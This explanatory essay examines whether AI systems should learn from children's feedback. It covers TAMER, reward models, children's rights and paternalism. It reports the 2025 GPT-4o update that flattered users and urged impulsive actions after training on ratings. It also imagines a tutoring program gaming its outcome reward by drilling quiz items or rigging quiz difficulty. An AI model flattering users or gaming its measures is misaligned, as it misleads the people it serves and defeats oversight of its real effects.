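# Should AI systems learn preferences from children's feedback and corrections?

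## How a system learns from a child's reactions

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns its goal from people's reactions to what it does. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the goal down as a rule. Robot toys, tutoring programs and chatbots use versions of preference learning, and some of their users are children, meaning anyone under 18. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether these systems should learn from children at all, and what they should try to learn.

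*Robots and Children that Learn Together* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a classroom study in which pupils taught French to a small humanoid robot. In one round of the game, a nine-year-old at a British primary school sees the English word "hand" and three French words on a tablet. The robot, which starts out picking at random, picks "tête", which means head. The child presses the button for an incorrect answer. The robot's eyes turn red, and the child and robot go over the right answer together. Meanwhile, a computer converts the press into −1 and lowers the stored value for answering "tête" to "hand". The next time "hand" comes up, the robot no longer picks "tête", because it picks the answer with the highest value.

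### The arithmetic of approval

The rule that lowers the value comes from TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed so that people who cannot program could train an agent by approving or disapproving of what it does. In the classroom version it reads:

new value = old value + α(h − old value)

Here h is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each press moves the value. The old value is a prediction of the child's reaction, so the bracket is the error in that prediction.

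If α is 0.5 and the value of the right answer, "main", starts at 0, one approval raises it to 0 + 0.5(1 − 0) = 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.5 + 0.5(1 − 0.5) = 0.75. If the child then marks "main" as incorrect, because her finger slips or she misremembers the word, the value drops to 0.75 + 0.5(−1 − 0.75) = −0.125. The robot now abandons the right answer, because the value of a French word it has never tried is still 0.

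At α = 0.5, a single disapproval takes the value below zero however many approvals came before it, because the latest press carries half the weight. With α = 0.1, the same three presses give 0.1, 0.19 and 0.071, so "main" keeps a positive value. But if the child really has changed her mind, a value close to 1 needs seven disapprovals in a row to turn negative at this setting. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and they wanted a learner that could follow such changes.

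TAMER also doesn't learn from silence. If the trainer presses nothing, its values stay the same, because the trainer may be content or may have stopped watching. The agent chooses actions for the immediate approval it predicts and ignores later approval, on the assumption that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects. That is a lot to ask of a nine-year-old, though there are few such effects to consider in a vocabulary game, where each answer stands alone.

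*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as a method that replaces the task's own reward with predicted human approval. It contrasts TAMER with later methods that treat approval as advice about which action to take, or as a measure of improvement over what the agent already does. Suppose a toy dog scores the strength of a child's smile, and the smile fades once the dog performs its trick perfectly every time. TAMER would lower the value of the trick, while a method that treats approval as a measure of improvement would take the fading smile to mean only that the dog has nothing left to improve.

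### Reward models

Five words with three possible answers each make 15 values, which fit in a small table. A chatbot can produce more replies than any table could hold, so engineers fit a reward model, a program that learns from people's feedback to predict how they would rate an action. Its prediction then serves as the reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. People choose between two answers to the same query, and the reward model learns from those choices how to score answers. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers.

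The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

P(person chooses A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two stories' scores. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If story A scores 1 point higher than story B, it predicts that the child will pick A 73 per cent of the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If a child picks A over B three times out of four, the fitted gap is about 1.1.

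The formula assumes that the person choosing has one scale of value, on which every reply has a fixed place, whatever the day and whoever is in the room. It also assumes that her mistakes are random and unbiased, and more common when two replies are close in value. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training by human feedback, Lambert rejects nearly all of this, arguing that preferences drift, depend on how the choice is framed, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions that a single score combines. If a child with circular preferences always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model gives each option in a pair a 50% chance.

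Systematic mistakes do more damage than random ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that human errors are systematic. For example, people are swayed by framing and by the first number they see. If children keep choosing the reply with a joke, the fitted model gives jokes a high score, whether the children like jokes or just didn't finish reading the other reply.

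### Explicit feedback, implicit feedback and corrections

Pressing the button is explicit feedback, which a person intends as a judgment. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with implicit feedback, which a system extracts from what people do anyway, such as facial expressions or remarks addressed to nobody in particular. A robot tutor by Gordon and colleagues learned only from implicit feedback. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it spent two months in preschool classrooms with 34 children while software measured each child's mood and engagement from their face. The robot's reward was a fixed weighted sum of the two measurements, so a child could train it without knowing that smiling had any effect.

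Li and colleagues asked 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, to train a video-game character with key presses while a camera recorded their faces. They told some visitors that facial expressions would count too, although the character learned only from the keys. Those visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, and software could then predict their key presses from their faces more accurately. An expression that someone puts on for the machine is explicit feedback, regardless of which sensor detects it.

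Corrections carry more information than verdicts. If there are three possible French words, "incorrect" rules out one and leaves two, while "it's *main*" identifies the right one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all such signals as choices from a set of options, where the person is more likely to pick an option with a higher reward. Someone who compares two replies chooses between those two. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside chooses among all the pushes they could have given, and someone who switches the robot off chooses that over letting it continue. The probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry pattern, with an added number, β, for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the chance of a mistake approaches zero.

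Jeon and colleagues warn that engineers have to guess which options a person was choosing among, and may guess wrong. This applies especially to implicit feedback, such as a push or a shrug, because the options aren't recorded. For example, a seven-year-old might drop a talking toy mid-sentence because dinner is ready. If the engineer assumed she was choosing only between playing on and stopping, the toy will record the sentence as a poor one.

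### Local learning and pooled training

A child's button press can change how that child's system treats them (local learning) or change a model that serves everybody (pooled training). Products differ a good deal in which they use.

Sony's toy robot dog, aibo, learns locally, in that praise from one household shapes that household's dog. According to Sony's *Getting to know aibo*, the dog may grow clingy or wild depending on how its owner raises it, and Sony's *Examples of the phrases that aibo can understand* lists "good boy" and "good job" among the phrases it takes as praise. The data can still leave the home, since raising an aibo requires a subscription to Sony's cloud service. The preschool tutor also learned locally, since it adapted its methods of motivation to each pupil. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) count a separate policy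 for each user among the main attractions of reinforcement learning.

Chatbots can go either way. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, left the shared language model untouched and stored two short lists of numbers for each user, one that persists across sessions and one that resets at the start of each. A program scans the user's next message for clues. "Incorrect" or "redo" counts as −1 and "thanks" as up to +1, and the result changes which of the user's remembered preferences the chatbot looks up next time. A teenager who wants to see every step in algebra would get every step, and nobody else's chatbot would change. (Hao and colleagues tested the design on simulated users.)

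Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used complaints pooled from many users as training data. They drew on more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which 26.5 per cent of user messages tried the same request again with some feedback and 1.25 per cent offered praise. A model rewrote each unsatisfactory reply to address the complaint. The researchers marked the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected, filtered out poor pairs, and trained on the rest. The result was one model for all users, which also takes in a summary of the individual user's tastes. Whether a minor's messages are used in this kind of training depends on company terms and privacy law.

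When a system pools feedback from millions of presses, one child's accidental press has almost no effect, while in a local system it has its full effect but harms nobody else. Averaging does not remove a bias that many users share, however, and the bias then affects every user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents an example. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The changes included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company attributed the problem to several changes in combination, and said the ratings had probably amplified it because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

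### What the objective could stand for

Training in all these systems increases some number, called the objective. Choosing what that number should represent, its target, is a separate decision. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes five possible targets: what a person instructs, what they intend, what their behaviour reveals that they prefer, what they would want if they were rational and informed, and what is good for them. The discussion mostly concerns one person and one machine. A child usually also has a guardian, a parent or other adult with legal responsibility for them, whose wishes are another possible target. For children, it is useful to distinguish four targets: the child's momentary reaction, the child's considered wish, the guardian's wish and the child's interests.

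A twelve-year-old with a fractions problem due in the morning might ask a tutoring program for the answer. If the program's target is her momentary reaction, it gives her the answer, and she types "thanks" and shuts the laptop. This is a revealed-preference target, which treats whatever a child chooses or reacts well to as the thing to provide. It is very convenient because children produce the data just by using the program.

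Her considered wish is what she would ask for if she knew the facts and thought it over. She might prefer a hint because she has a test on Friday, or she might stick with her request, for instance because she has already solved nine problems just like it. No button records which she would choose, so the program has to estimate it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* concedes that making such an estimate means applying a corrective filter to the preferences people show.

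A child's father may want her to work out a homework problem alone. Or he may want the homework finished by nine so that she gets some sleep, in which case his wish matches her momentary reaction. A guardian's wish is therefore not always a paternalistic target, meaning one based on a judgment of what is good for the child whether or not she wants it.

She has an interest in learning fractions, but also in sleeping and in getting some practice at running her own affairs. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* lists similar goods under well-being, ranging from education and health to autonomy and a sense of self-worth. A program that aimed to serve these interests would withhold the answer on some evenings and give it on others, and her reactions would be weak evidence of which to do. Some of the robots in Akalin and Loutfi's survey take their reward from how well the person performs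 the task. That reward tracks the person's interests better than a smile does, at least where the task is worth doing well.

### Feedback as evidence and feedback as the target

Now the program offers a hint and the girl presses thumbs-down. Under TAMER with α = 0.5, the value of hinting falls from 0 to −0.5, and after a few evenings of this the program gives out answers. Here the system uses her press as the learning target. It could instead treat the press as evidence about something else, such as whether hints help her learn.

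Jeon and colleagues do the second kind of calculation with Bayes' rule, which makes the new belief proportional to the old belief times the probability of the feedback if that belief is true. They apply it to the reward a person has in mind, but it works for any target that can be connected to the feedback. In an invented example, the program starts with a 50 per cent belief that hints help this girl. Children press thumbs-down on 60 per cent of the hints that help and 80 per cent of those that don't, since hints are annoying either way. After she presses thumbs-down, the belief falls to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 43 per cent. This drop is small, and a decent quiz score the next day could easily outweigh it.

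Several writers on this subject favour treating people's reactions as evidence rather than as the reward itself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that clicks and choices are not a sufficient guide, because the preferences behind them may be misinformed, harmful or adapted to poor circumstances. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that preferences shift too much with time and context to be the target of any general-purpose assistant. They would reserve learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on a single scale. Choosing a toy dog's next trick might be such a task, but deciding how much help to give with homework seems much less like one. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, which treats the rating as evidence, but the update put the ratings directly into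 the reward.

In the French game the difference hardly shows, because the target is correct French and a teacher can check any press against the answer key. Homework help has no answer key, so the evidence approach depends on the two percentages, 60 and 80, and can fail without anyone noticing. If this girl dislikes every hint, useful or useless, ten thumbs-down contain no more information than one. A program that counts them as ten independent signals lowers its estimate from 50 per cent to about 5 and stops giving hints, just as TAMER would. More presses cannot correct the mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that the same behaviour always fits several combinations of goals and errors, so the percentages must come from another source, such as tests of what children learned from the hints they disliked.

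## The case for learning from children directly

Adults write the software, choose the data and set the objective of every system described so far. The legal argument for giving children a say begins with Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 treaty that almost every country has ratified, though the United States has not. Under Article 12, a child who can form her own views has "the right to express those views freely in all matters affecting the child". Governments must also ensure that her views get "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child".

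The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, interprets the child's right to be heard in *General comment No. 12* (2009). The Committee rejects any minimum age for this right. It tells governments to presume that a child can form views instead of making her prove it, and it does not require her to understand every side of the matter. It also wants adults to respect the ways very young children show what they prefer, such as play, body language, facial expressions and drawing. Children of the same age differ in experience and in the support they get, so adults have to assess each child rather than use age alone to decide how much her view counts. This assessment matters more when the outcome will have a greater effect on her life.

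On this reading, a four-year-old who pushes a talking bear away while it is singing has expressed a view. If the bear learns to sing less, her view has had some weight. The bear's makers can't object that she is too young to have an opinion about singing, and the Committee asks adults to design play around children's preferences.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) asks governments to ensure that digital companies engage with children and give their views "due consideration when developing products and services". General comments interpret the treaty and do not bind companies directly. But in a joint letter of March 2026, the 5Rights Foundation (2026) and its co-signatories argued that the comment makes technology companies responsible for respecting children's rights in what they build, and that the time for voluntary promises is over.

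An AI system can learn from a child without giving her the final word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* describes the right to be heard as a substitute for the right to choose, giving the child a chance to influence the adult who will choose for her. It cites the philosopher Harry Brighouse's distinction between consultative views, which inform a decision, and authoritative views, which settle it. TAMER, the button-press method from the French game, makes a child's press authoritative because the robot's values come only from those presses. A program that treats the press as evidence makes it consultative, which fits "due weight" much better.

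A defender can reply that the difference between hearing a child and letting the child decide hardly matters when the stakes are low. If a girl wants her toy dog to dance instead of fetching a ball, the outcome matters little to anyone else, and an adult who listened to her and then overruled her would need a reason. The Committee also condemns tokenism, meaning listening to children without giving their views any weight, and a thumbs-down button that has no effect would be an example.

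The same documents set conditions that some learning systems do not meet. A child must be free to stay silent and must not be manipulated when she speaks. Adults should tell her beforehand what her views could affect and afterwards how they used them. The preschool robot that took its reward from children's faces, whether or not they knew it, is hard to reconcile with any of these conditions. In its 2021 comment, the Committee also says governments should outlaw the use of emotional analytics to promote products to children, and encourages them to prohibit emotional inference that interferes with children's freedom of thought. Asking adults to respect a frown is consistent with restricting software that scores it, because a teacher who sees a frown can ask what is wrong.

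Pooled training makes the duty to report back hard to meet, because a company can't tell a child what effect her button press had among a million others. The company could still tell children as a group what they had asked for and what changed as a result, and the Committee recognises that groups have a right to be heard. Local learning from explicit feedback is the easiest case to defend under Article 12, where a child who knows what the button is for presses it and sees the toy behave differently.

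### The same standard at every age

Article 12 lets the weight given to a child's view vary with age and maturity. Child liberationists, mostly American writers of the 1970s and early 1980s, opposed this kind of distinction by age. Holt (1974), in *Free the Children; They Need Room to Grow*, wanted to offer the rights and duties of adults to any young person "of whatever age, who wants to make use of them". His list includes voting, working for money, privacy and directing one's own education. He compared childhood to a walled garden and wanted a gate for children who had come to experience it as a prison, without forcing out those who enjoyed it.

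Holt's attack on professional helpers applies fairly well to tutoring programs. He argued that people who make a life's work of helping others need them to be helpless, and come to treat a refusal of help as ingratitude or a mistake. Because nobody can guarantee that compulsory helpers will be kind or competent, the only remedy he saw was to let everyone decide whether, when and by whom to be helped. If the twelve-year-old with the fractions problem asked for the answer, got a hint for the fourth evening running and gave it a thumbs-down, that would be, for Holt, a decision about her own education, and the program ought to comply.

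Liberationists also denied that a birthday marks a real change in ability. Someone a month short of eighteen differs very little from someone a month past it, and plenty of adults misunderstand their options or want inconsistent things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual answer, which is that a threshold has to fall somewhere and that testing every person's competence would be expensive and open to bias and corruption. That answer works better for voting than for software, because a tutoring program already keeps a separate record for each pupil and could check whether a pupil's ratings predict what she learns, whatever her age.

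The philosopher Howard Cohen argued that even a child who judges poorly could borrow the ability she lacks, as adults do when they hire lawyers, doctors and accountants. He imagined "child agents" who would advise children on using their rights. The encyclopedia objects that if the child must follow the advice, the agent is a paternalist. If she may ignore it, she still has to rely on her own poor judgment, and if she can tell good advice from bad, she didn't need an agent. That last step doesn't seem to follow. A person can understand an explanation she could never have produced herself, which is why adults pay for advice they are free to ignore. A tutoring program could act as such an agent by warning the girl that copying the answer will leave her less ready for Friday's test, and then doing as she asks.

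The best-known objections target the conclusion that children should have every adult right. *Children's Rights* (2024), a book chapter, describes two. David Archard points out that even if children are more competent than adults assume, it only follows that they deserve more freedom than they get now. Laura Purdy argues that equal rights could harm children. The chapter accepts both points as limits on equal rights, but says that neither refutes the more modest claim that whatever test justifies restricting a person's freedom should be the same for everybody.

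That modest claim matters for companies that train on ratings. One obvious reason to discard children's ratings is that children reward what pleases them over what helps them, but ratings from ChatGPT's general users had much the same fault in the GPT-4o episode. A company that discards minors' ratings for this reason but still trains on adults' should provide some evidence that minors' ratings are worse. It could also treat everyone equally by training on nobody's ratings. Liberationism therefore supports treating children's and adults' ratings alike, but it doesn't establish that anyone's approval is a good training target.

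### Choices as evidence of the chooser's good

Economists have an argument for treating choices as at least a guide to what the target should be. They usually measure how well off people are by whether they get what they would choose. Thoma (2020) describes the ideal behind this as anti-paternalist: neither economists nor anyone else should decide for a person what counts as good for her, and only the interests of other people can justify overriding her wishes.

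Respect for children is one reason to learn from them directly. Another is that they know things about their own preferences that a system's designers don't. A six-year-old choosing between two bedtime stories knows which one frightened her last week and which one she is tired of, and an engineer in another city knows neither. A system that learns from her choice can use that knowledge without anyone interviewing her, which helps because she might not be able to explain it.

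The child does not have to be an especially good judge, only a better one than her teacher. Suppose, using invented figures, that one of the two stories suits her better, that she picks it 70 per cent of the time, that her teacher would pick it 60 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. She is right and the teacher wrong in 28 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.4), and the reverse is true in 18 per cent (0.3 × 0.6). When they disagree, then, she is right 61 per cent of the time, so a program should follow her even though she is wrong 30 per cent of the time overall. For choosing fractions exercises, the teacher might well be the better judge, and then the program should follow the teacher.

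Choices deserve this trust only if several things are true of the person choosing. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, takes three premises from the economist Douglas Bernheim: each person is the best judge of her own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern her judgments, and those preferences guide her choices. Sunstein warns that all three might be false. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, add that people sometimes choose for someone else's sake. For example, a boy who kindly picks the story his little sister likes reveals very little about his own taste in stories. Hausman and McPherson also note that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them.

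Hausman and McPherson conclude that getting what one prefers is not the same as being well off, but they defend preferences as good, though fallible, evidence of well-being. Sarch (2015) replies that they have not shown this evidence to be reliable enough, or even the best available. The exchange concerns preferences in general, so the economist's argument is incomplete for adults as well as children.

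Children probably meet the conditions for some choices but not others. (Researchers have tested whether children choose consistently at all.) A child learns within a minute whether a joke is funny, and can easily pick a different one next time. The effects of choosing between a hint and an answer appear days later, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened that week. Sunstein asks regulators to be humble about choices that mainly affect the chooser, at least when she is informed and free enough from bias. A child choosing a joke, a story or a toy dog's trick comes reasonably close to that description.

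The economist's argument is also about choices rather than reactions in general. Someone who picks story A over story B has compared two options she knows about, but a smile, a long session or a dropped toy may involve no comparison. The argument therefore gives little support to using much of the implicit feedback that systems can collect from children.

### Who fills the gap

Developers who leave out children's feedback still have to decide what children want, and must get the answer from somewhere else. *ChildEval* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in July 2026, was designed to measure whether chatbots can pick up and follow the preferences of children aged 3 to 6, but a language model wrote those preferences. The researchers, who work for China Mobile, had Qwen2.5-72B write 29,000 profiles of imaginary children, two preferences for each child, and conversations of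 six to ten turns that hint at the preference without stating it. After filtering, 46,000 preferences remained. The topics came from published work on child development and from guidelines of China's education ministry.

A version of the same model graded the chatbots' replies. To judge whether a reply would hold a child's interest, it checked for lively touches such as playful particles, repeated syllables and culturally familiar scenes. These may be the right things to check for, and a few hours in a nursery school would give some indication, but no child took part in the study at any stage. Human annotators checked 600 examples. They agreed with the model 89 per cent of the time on whether a reply followed the stated preference, and more than 99 per cent of the time on the criteria for child-friendly conversation. These figures are good evidence that the model grades as the annotators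 do, but they are not evidence of how four-year-olds would respond.

Luo and colleagues then trained a small chatbot on the data, and its scores rose substantially. The chatbot was trained to satisfy preferences generated by a larger model, and a version of that larger model judged the results. The researchers acknowledge that collecting conversations from young children raises serious ethical, legal and privacy problems, and they present the benchmark as a controlled diagnostic tool, not as an attempt to reproduce how real children talk. Nobody has shown that the generated preferences are wrong, but a developer who trained on them would have no way to find out, because every check in the process also comes from adults or from a model.

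Simply adding children's feedback to a common pool may do little for them. Suppose children supply 5 per cent of the ratings and choose story A over story B 80 per cent of the time, while adults choose B 80 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented too.) A then wins 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23 per cent of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, B scores 1.21 points higher than A, compared with 1.39 without the children's ratings. In both cases the chatbot tells children the story that most of them like less. Their ratings only help them if the system scores stories separately for children, which requires knowing or guessing which users are children.

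A more basic objection is that when products serve children poorly, the remedy is to test them with children, which is different from training on children's approval. For example, speech recognition software trained mostly on adult voices makes more errors with children, who have shorter vocal tracts and less settled pronunciation. Training on accurately transcribed recordings of children helps fix this, and it doesn't require feedback from them about whether they liked the system's replies.

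In *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) studied how pupils at a middle school used and misused a chatbot, then wrote questions by hand to test whether chatbots refuse unsafe requests from children. The six models tested varied widely in how often they refused. The pupils' behaviour showed the researchers what to test for, but pupils' approval would have been a poor reward for training a chatbot to refuse such requests, since a pupil who wants an unsafe answer is unlikely to give a refusal a thumbs-up.

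Another alternative is to ask children, who may not favour more data collection. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child drew on a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries for its comment on the digital environment. The children valued what technology gave them, but some worried about who would see their data, and one asked, "Why collect it? How is it being collected?" The consultation took place before chatbots became common, so it doesn't establish what children think about training chatbots. But it suggests that a company that takes children's views seriously should ask them about the training too.

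Defenders of direct learning can accept all of this and still argue that tests and consultations miss differences between individual children. Testing with a few hundred six-year-olds might show that most of them enjoy repeated syllables, but it cannot identify the boy who finds them babyish, and he may never be in a test group. His toy could learn this from him in an afternoon. It is hard to think of a better source than the child for such differences when a wrong guess does little harm and the child can see what the button does.

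## The case for aiming at the child's interests instead

In *On Liberty* (1859), probably the best-known defence of letting people run their own lives, John Stuart Mill argued that nobody may force a person to do something merely because it would be good for that person. He limited this principle to "human beings in the maturity of their faculties", which excluded children. He wrote that those who still need others to take care of them "must be protected against their own actions as well as against external injury".

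For roughly these reasons, many people accept software that overrules a child for her own good, though they would resent it if it did the same to an adult. They want a tutoring program to aim at what helps the child, even when she asks for something else. Later philosophers have given fuller arguments for this view, and engineers have several ways to build software that follows it.

### Mill's exception

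Mill thought human judgment deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes, through experience and by discussing what it means, not because adults generally choose well. He concluded that liberty is the right principle only for people who can improve through free and equal discussion. If children can't yet correct themselves in this way, adults may protect them from their own choices until they can.

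That premise is true of a two-year-old with a marble in her mouth, but less clearly true of a twelve-year-old who wants the answer to a fractions problem. The twelve-year-old can follow an explanation of why copying the answer will hurt her on Friday's test. Mill's exception lasts until the legal age of adulthood, but his reason for it seems to stop applying earlier, and at different ages for different decisions.

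Mill also applied the exception to "backward states of society", and defended despotism over "barbarians" so long as the despot aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Hardly anyone accepts this now, and it is a warning about how easily people with power conclude that others cannot judge for themselves. But his condition is still a sensible one for software, and a company that overrides children's requests to help them learn should have to show that the children learn more.

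Mill's principle concerns force, and he allowed reasoning, persuading and entreating even with adults. A program that offers a hint when a girl asks for the answer doesn't force her to do anything, since she can ask her brother or another chatbot. Offering the hint therefore needs less justification than compulsory schooling, at least while she has such alternatives.

### Choices that are not yet the child's own

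Schapiro (2003), in *Childhood and Personhood*, argues that a bad choice alone can't justify overruling someone, because adults have a right to choose badly. An injured adult may refuse life-saving treatment, and an adult who cannot read may turn down lessons. Schapiro tries to answer Howard Cohen, the liberationist who wanted child agents, while accepting his premise that respect for a person can't depend on approving of her choices.

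Schapiro first made this argument in *What is a child?* (1999). In rough outline, it holds that forcing help on an adult is wrong because doing so takes over a decision that belongs to the adult. A decision belongs to a person only if she stands behind it. Causing it isn't enough, which Schapiro compares to the way a person can hold an object without owning it. To stand behind a decision, a person needs a settled point of view from which she accepts some of her impulses and rejects others. Children are still forming one, so overruling a child doesn't take over a decision that was fully hers.

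Schapiro compares a child to a severely depressed friend who sets out to quit a job she normally enjoys. Someone who distracts the friend until the mood passes can reasonably believe that the decision came from the depression rather than from her, because she is no longer herself. The comparison extends to a child because she has not yet become herself.

A child's inability to govern herself does not by itself give adults the right to take charge, because her impulses and the adults around her are both outside forces. Schapiro argues that adults have to earn their authority by governing her better than impulse would. They must protect her interests, including her interest in learning to govern herself, and act as far as possible on principles she could later adopt as her own. A kind adult who keeps a child dependent fails this test, and so would a tutoring program that a pupil could never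 do without.

The argument weakens the main reason for targeting revealed preferences, which is that doing so seems to defer to the child. If Schapiro is right, a toy that maximises a four-year-old's smiles responds to whichever impulse was strongest when the camera was on. The toy's maker can also influence which impulse is strongest, for instance by adding a jingle.

PLATO, an American organisation that promotes philosophy for young people, published a reply titled *What Is a Child?*. Its writer, who does philosophy with children, reports that children deliberate reliably and are often clear about the principles they use to choose among their desires. The writer adds that some people under 17 have a settled character and some over 21 do not.

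Schapiro can respond that she is justifying a general practice, not every act within it. In 1999 she suggested that children gain authority over their lives one area at a time. By 2003 she instead held that the argument first establishes adults' authority over children as a class, and that how well children choose then determines which freedoms adults should give them. The earlier version looks more useful for software, because a ten-year-old may have a considered view about stories but none about how to study, and a program can treat the two differently. Schapiro's claim that instinct still largely governs children's motives is also much more plausible for toddlers than for sixteen-year-olds, so her argument gives less support to overruling teenagers.

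### An open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg started from the adult that the child will become. His 1980 paper, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, distinguishes two kinds of children's rights, as summarised in a 2001 *Philosophy of Education* article also called *Child's Right to an Open Future*. Dependency rights are rights to things such as food, shelter and care. Rights-in-trust are adult freedoms that a child can't use yet and that others must save for her. For example, a baby can't yet use a right to walk where she likes, but cutting off her legs would violate that right in advance.

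The first premise is that adults have a right to choose their own work, beliefs and way of life. The second is that some events in childhood remove those choices before the person is able to make them. So someone has to protect the options during childhood if the adult is to be able to use that right. Feinberg compares this guardian to a trustee, who protects the options from other people, including parents, and partly from the child herself.

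A trustee doesn't need to know which life would be best for the child, only which options the child is about to lose. Protecting those options also limits what a parent may ask for. If a father told a tutoring program to teach his daughter only what she would need in the family shop, the objection would be the same as if a girl asked it to do all her homework: either request could limit what the child can do later. Several years of copied answers might rule out any career that needs algebra, though a single one would not. Anyone rating replies one at a time can easily miss this cumulative effect.

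Claudia Mills, another philosopher, objected that nobody can keep all of a child's options open. An hour spent practicing the violin can't be spent swimming, and a child who samples everything may never get good enough at anything to pursue it seriously. Maximizing a child's options is therefore a poor objective for a machine. Writers on cloning and genetic selection also often invoke the right to an open future, and *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* reports considerable dispute about how such techniques would threaten it.

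A defender of the child's right to an open future can give up maximising her options and settle for a minimum, such as reading, arithmetic, health and the freedom to change course later. Feinberg also suggested that guardians favour the options that suit a child's natural tendencies. But adults discover those tendencies largely by noticing what she enjoys and returns to, so her reactions are still evidence of which options to favour. In *No right to an open future*, Millum argues that no compelling argument supports a distinct right of this kind. He holds that the sound claims people make in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. If he is correct, a designer can't appeal to a separate right to an open future but still has to protect the child's options, because having them is in her interests.

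Schapiro and Feinberg both focus on the child's future as an adult, and a toy built on their arguments alone might turn every game into vocabulary practice. Others hold that childhood has goods of its own, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood* covers in a separate section. A girl who spends every waking hour at the piano may have a splendid future and still have missed some of these goods. Schapiro partly answers this by describing play as the way children try on different selves, but that still treats play as training. It seems better to count enjoyment and free time among a child's present interests. The child usually knows best what she enjoys, so for a toy dog, the paternalistic target and the revealed-preference target would lead to much the same tricks.

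### Three ways to build the target

Engineers can't measure a child's interests directly, so they need something measurable to represent them. The simplest method is to have a parent or teacher give the ratings, and let the program learn from them as it would have learned from the child's. This requires an adult who sees what happened, knows the child and has the time. If thirty pupils each get ten hints a day, their teacher has 300 hints to rate daily, and she will probably rate only a few or rush through them all. Adults also have their own goals, such as a quiet classroom.

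Two adults may also disagree. Suppose a program uses the TAMER rule with α = 0.5, the value of giving the answer stays at 0, and a girl's mother approves of a hint that her father disapproves of. The program then follows whichever parent gave feedback last. If the mother presses first, the value of hinting goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to −0.25, so the program stops giving hints. If the father presses first, the value goes from 0 to −0.5 and then to 0.25, so the program keeps giving hints.

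Engineers can avoid relying on adults' opinions of each hint by rewarding a measured outcome, such as the gain between two quizzes. They then need a test that measures what matters, and a way to decide which of the program's actions caused the gain. If a girl gets forty hints between Monday's quiz and Friday's and her score rises by three marks, the gain alone doesn't show which hints helped, or how much was due to a good night's sleep or help from a relative. Engineers would need data from many pupils, not just one child, to average out such outside influences.

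Outcome rewards also fail when the program improves the measure without improving what it stands for. It could drill the types of question that come up on the quiz or, if it sets the quizzes, make Monday's harder than Friday's. And a quiz says little about self-worth, or about practice in running one's own affairs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do list maths homework among the tasks narrow enough for a single learned score, because people know how to weigh correctness against length. But a well-solved problem is an easier thing to score than a girl who understands it. (Researchers have tested tutors that reward learning and tutors that adults teach.)

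Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards people have for the role it plays. The standards for a good tutor, for example, differ from what any one pupil enjoys or any one parent wants. People's preferences serve only as data for learning what those standards are. They argue that much chatbot training already works like this, whatever its developers call it. A rater who compares two replies is usually judging which one follows the instructions better, not which one she would like as a user. To build a tutor this way, a company could write down what good tutors do, ask raters which of two replies a good tutor would give, and fit a reward model to their choices.

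The paper sketches an ideal general-purpose assistant, which admits uncertainty about what a person wants and doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. It recognises that the person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and it respects other people. Some of this suits children well, because their requests can conflict with their values, as when a girl who wants to pass Friday's test asks for the answer tonight. Other parts assume an adult user, since a good tutor isn't neutral about whether a twelve-year-old should learn fractions. Designers would have to write separate standards for children, and probably different ones for different ages.

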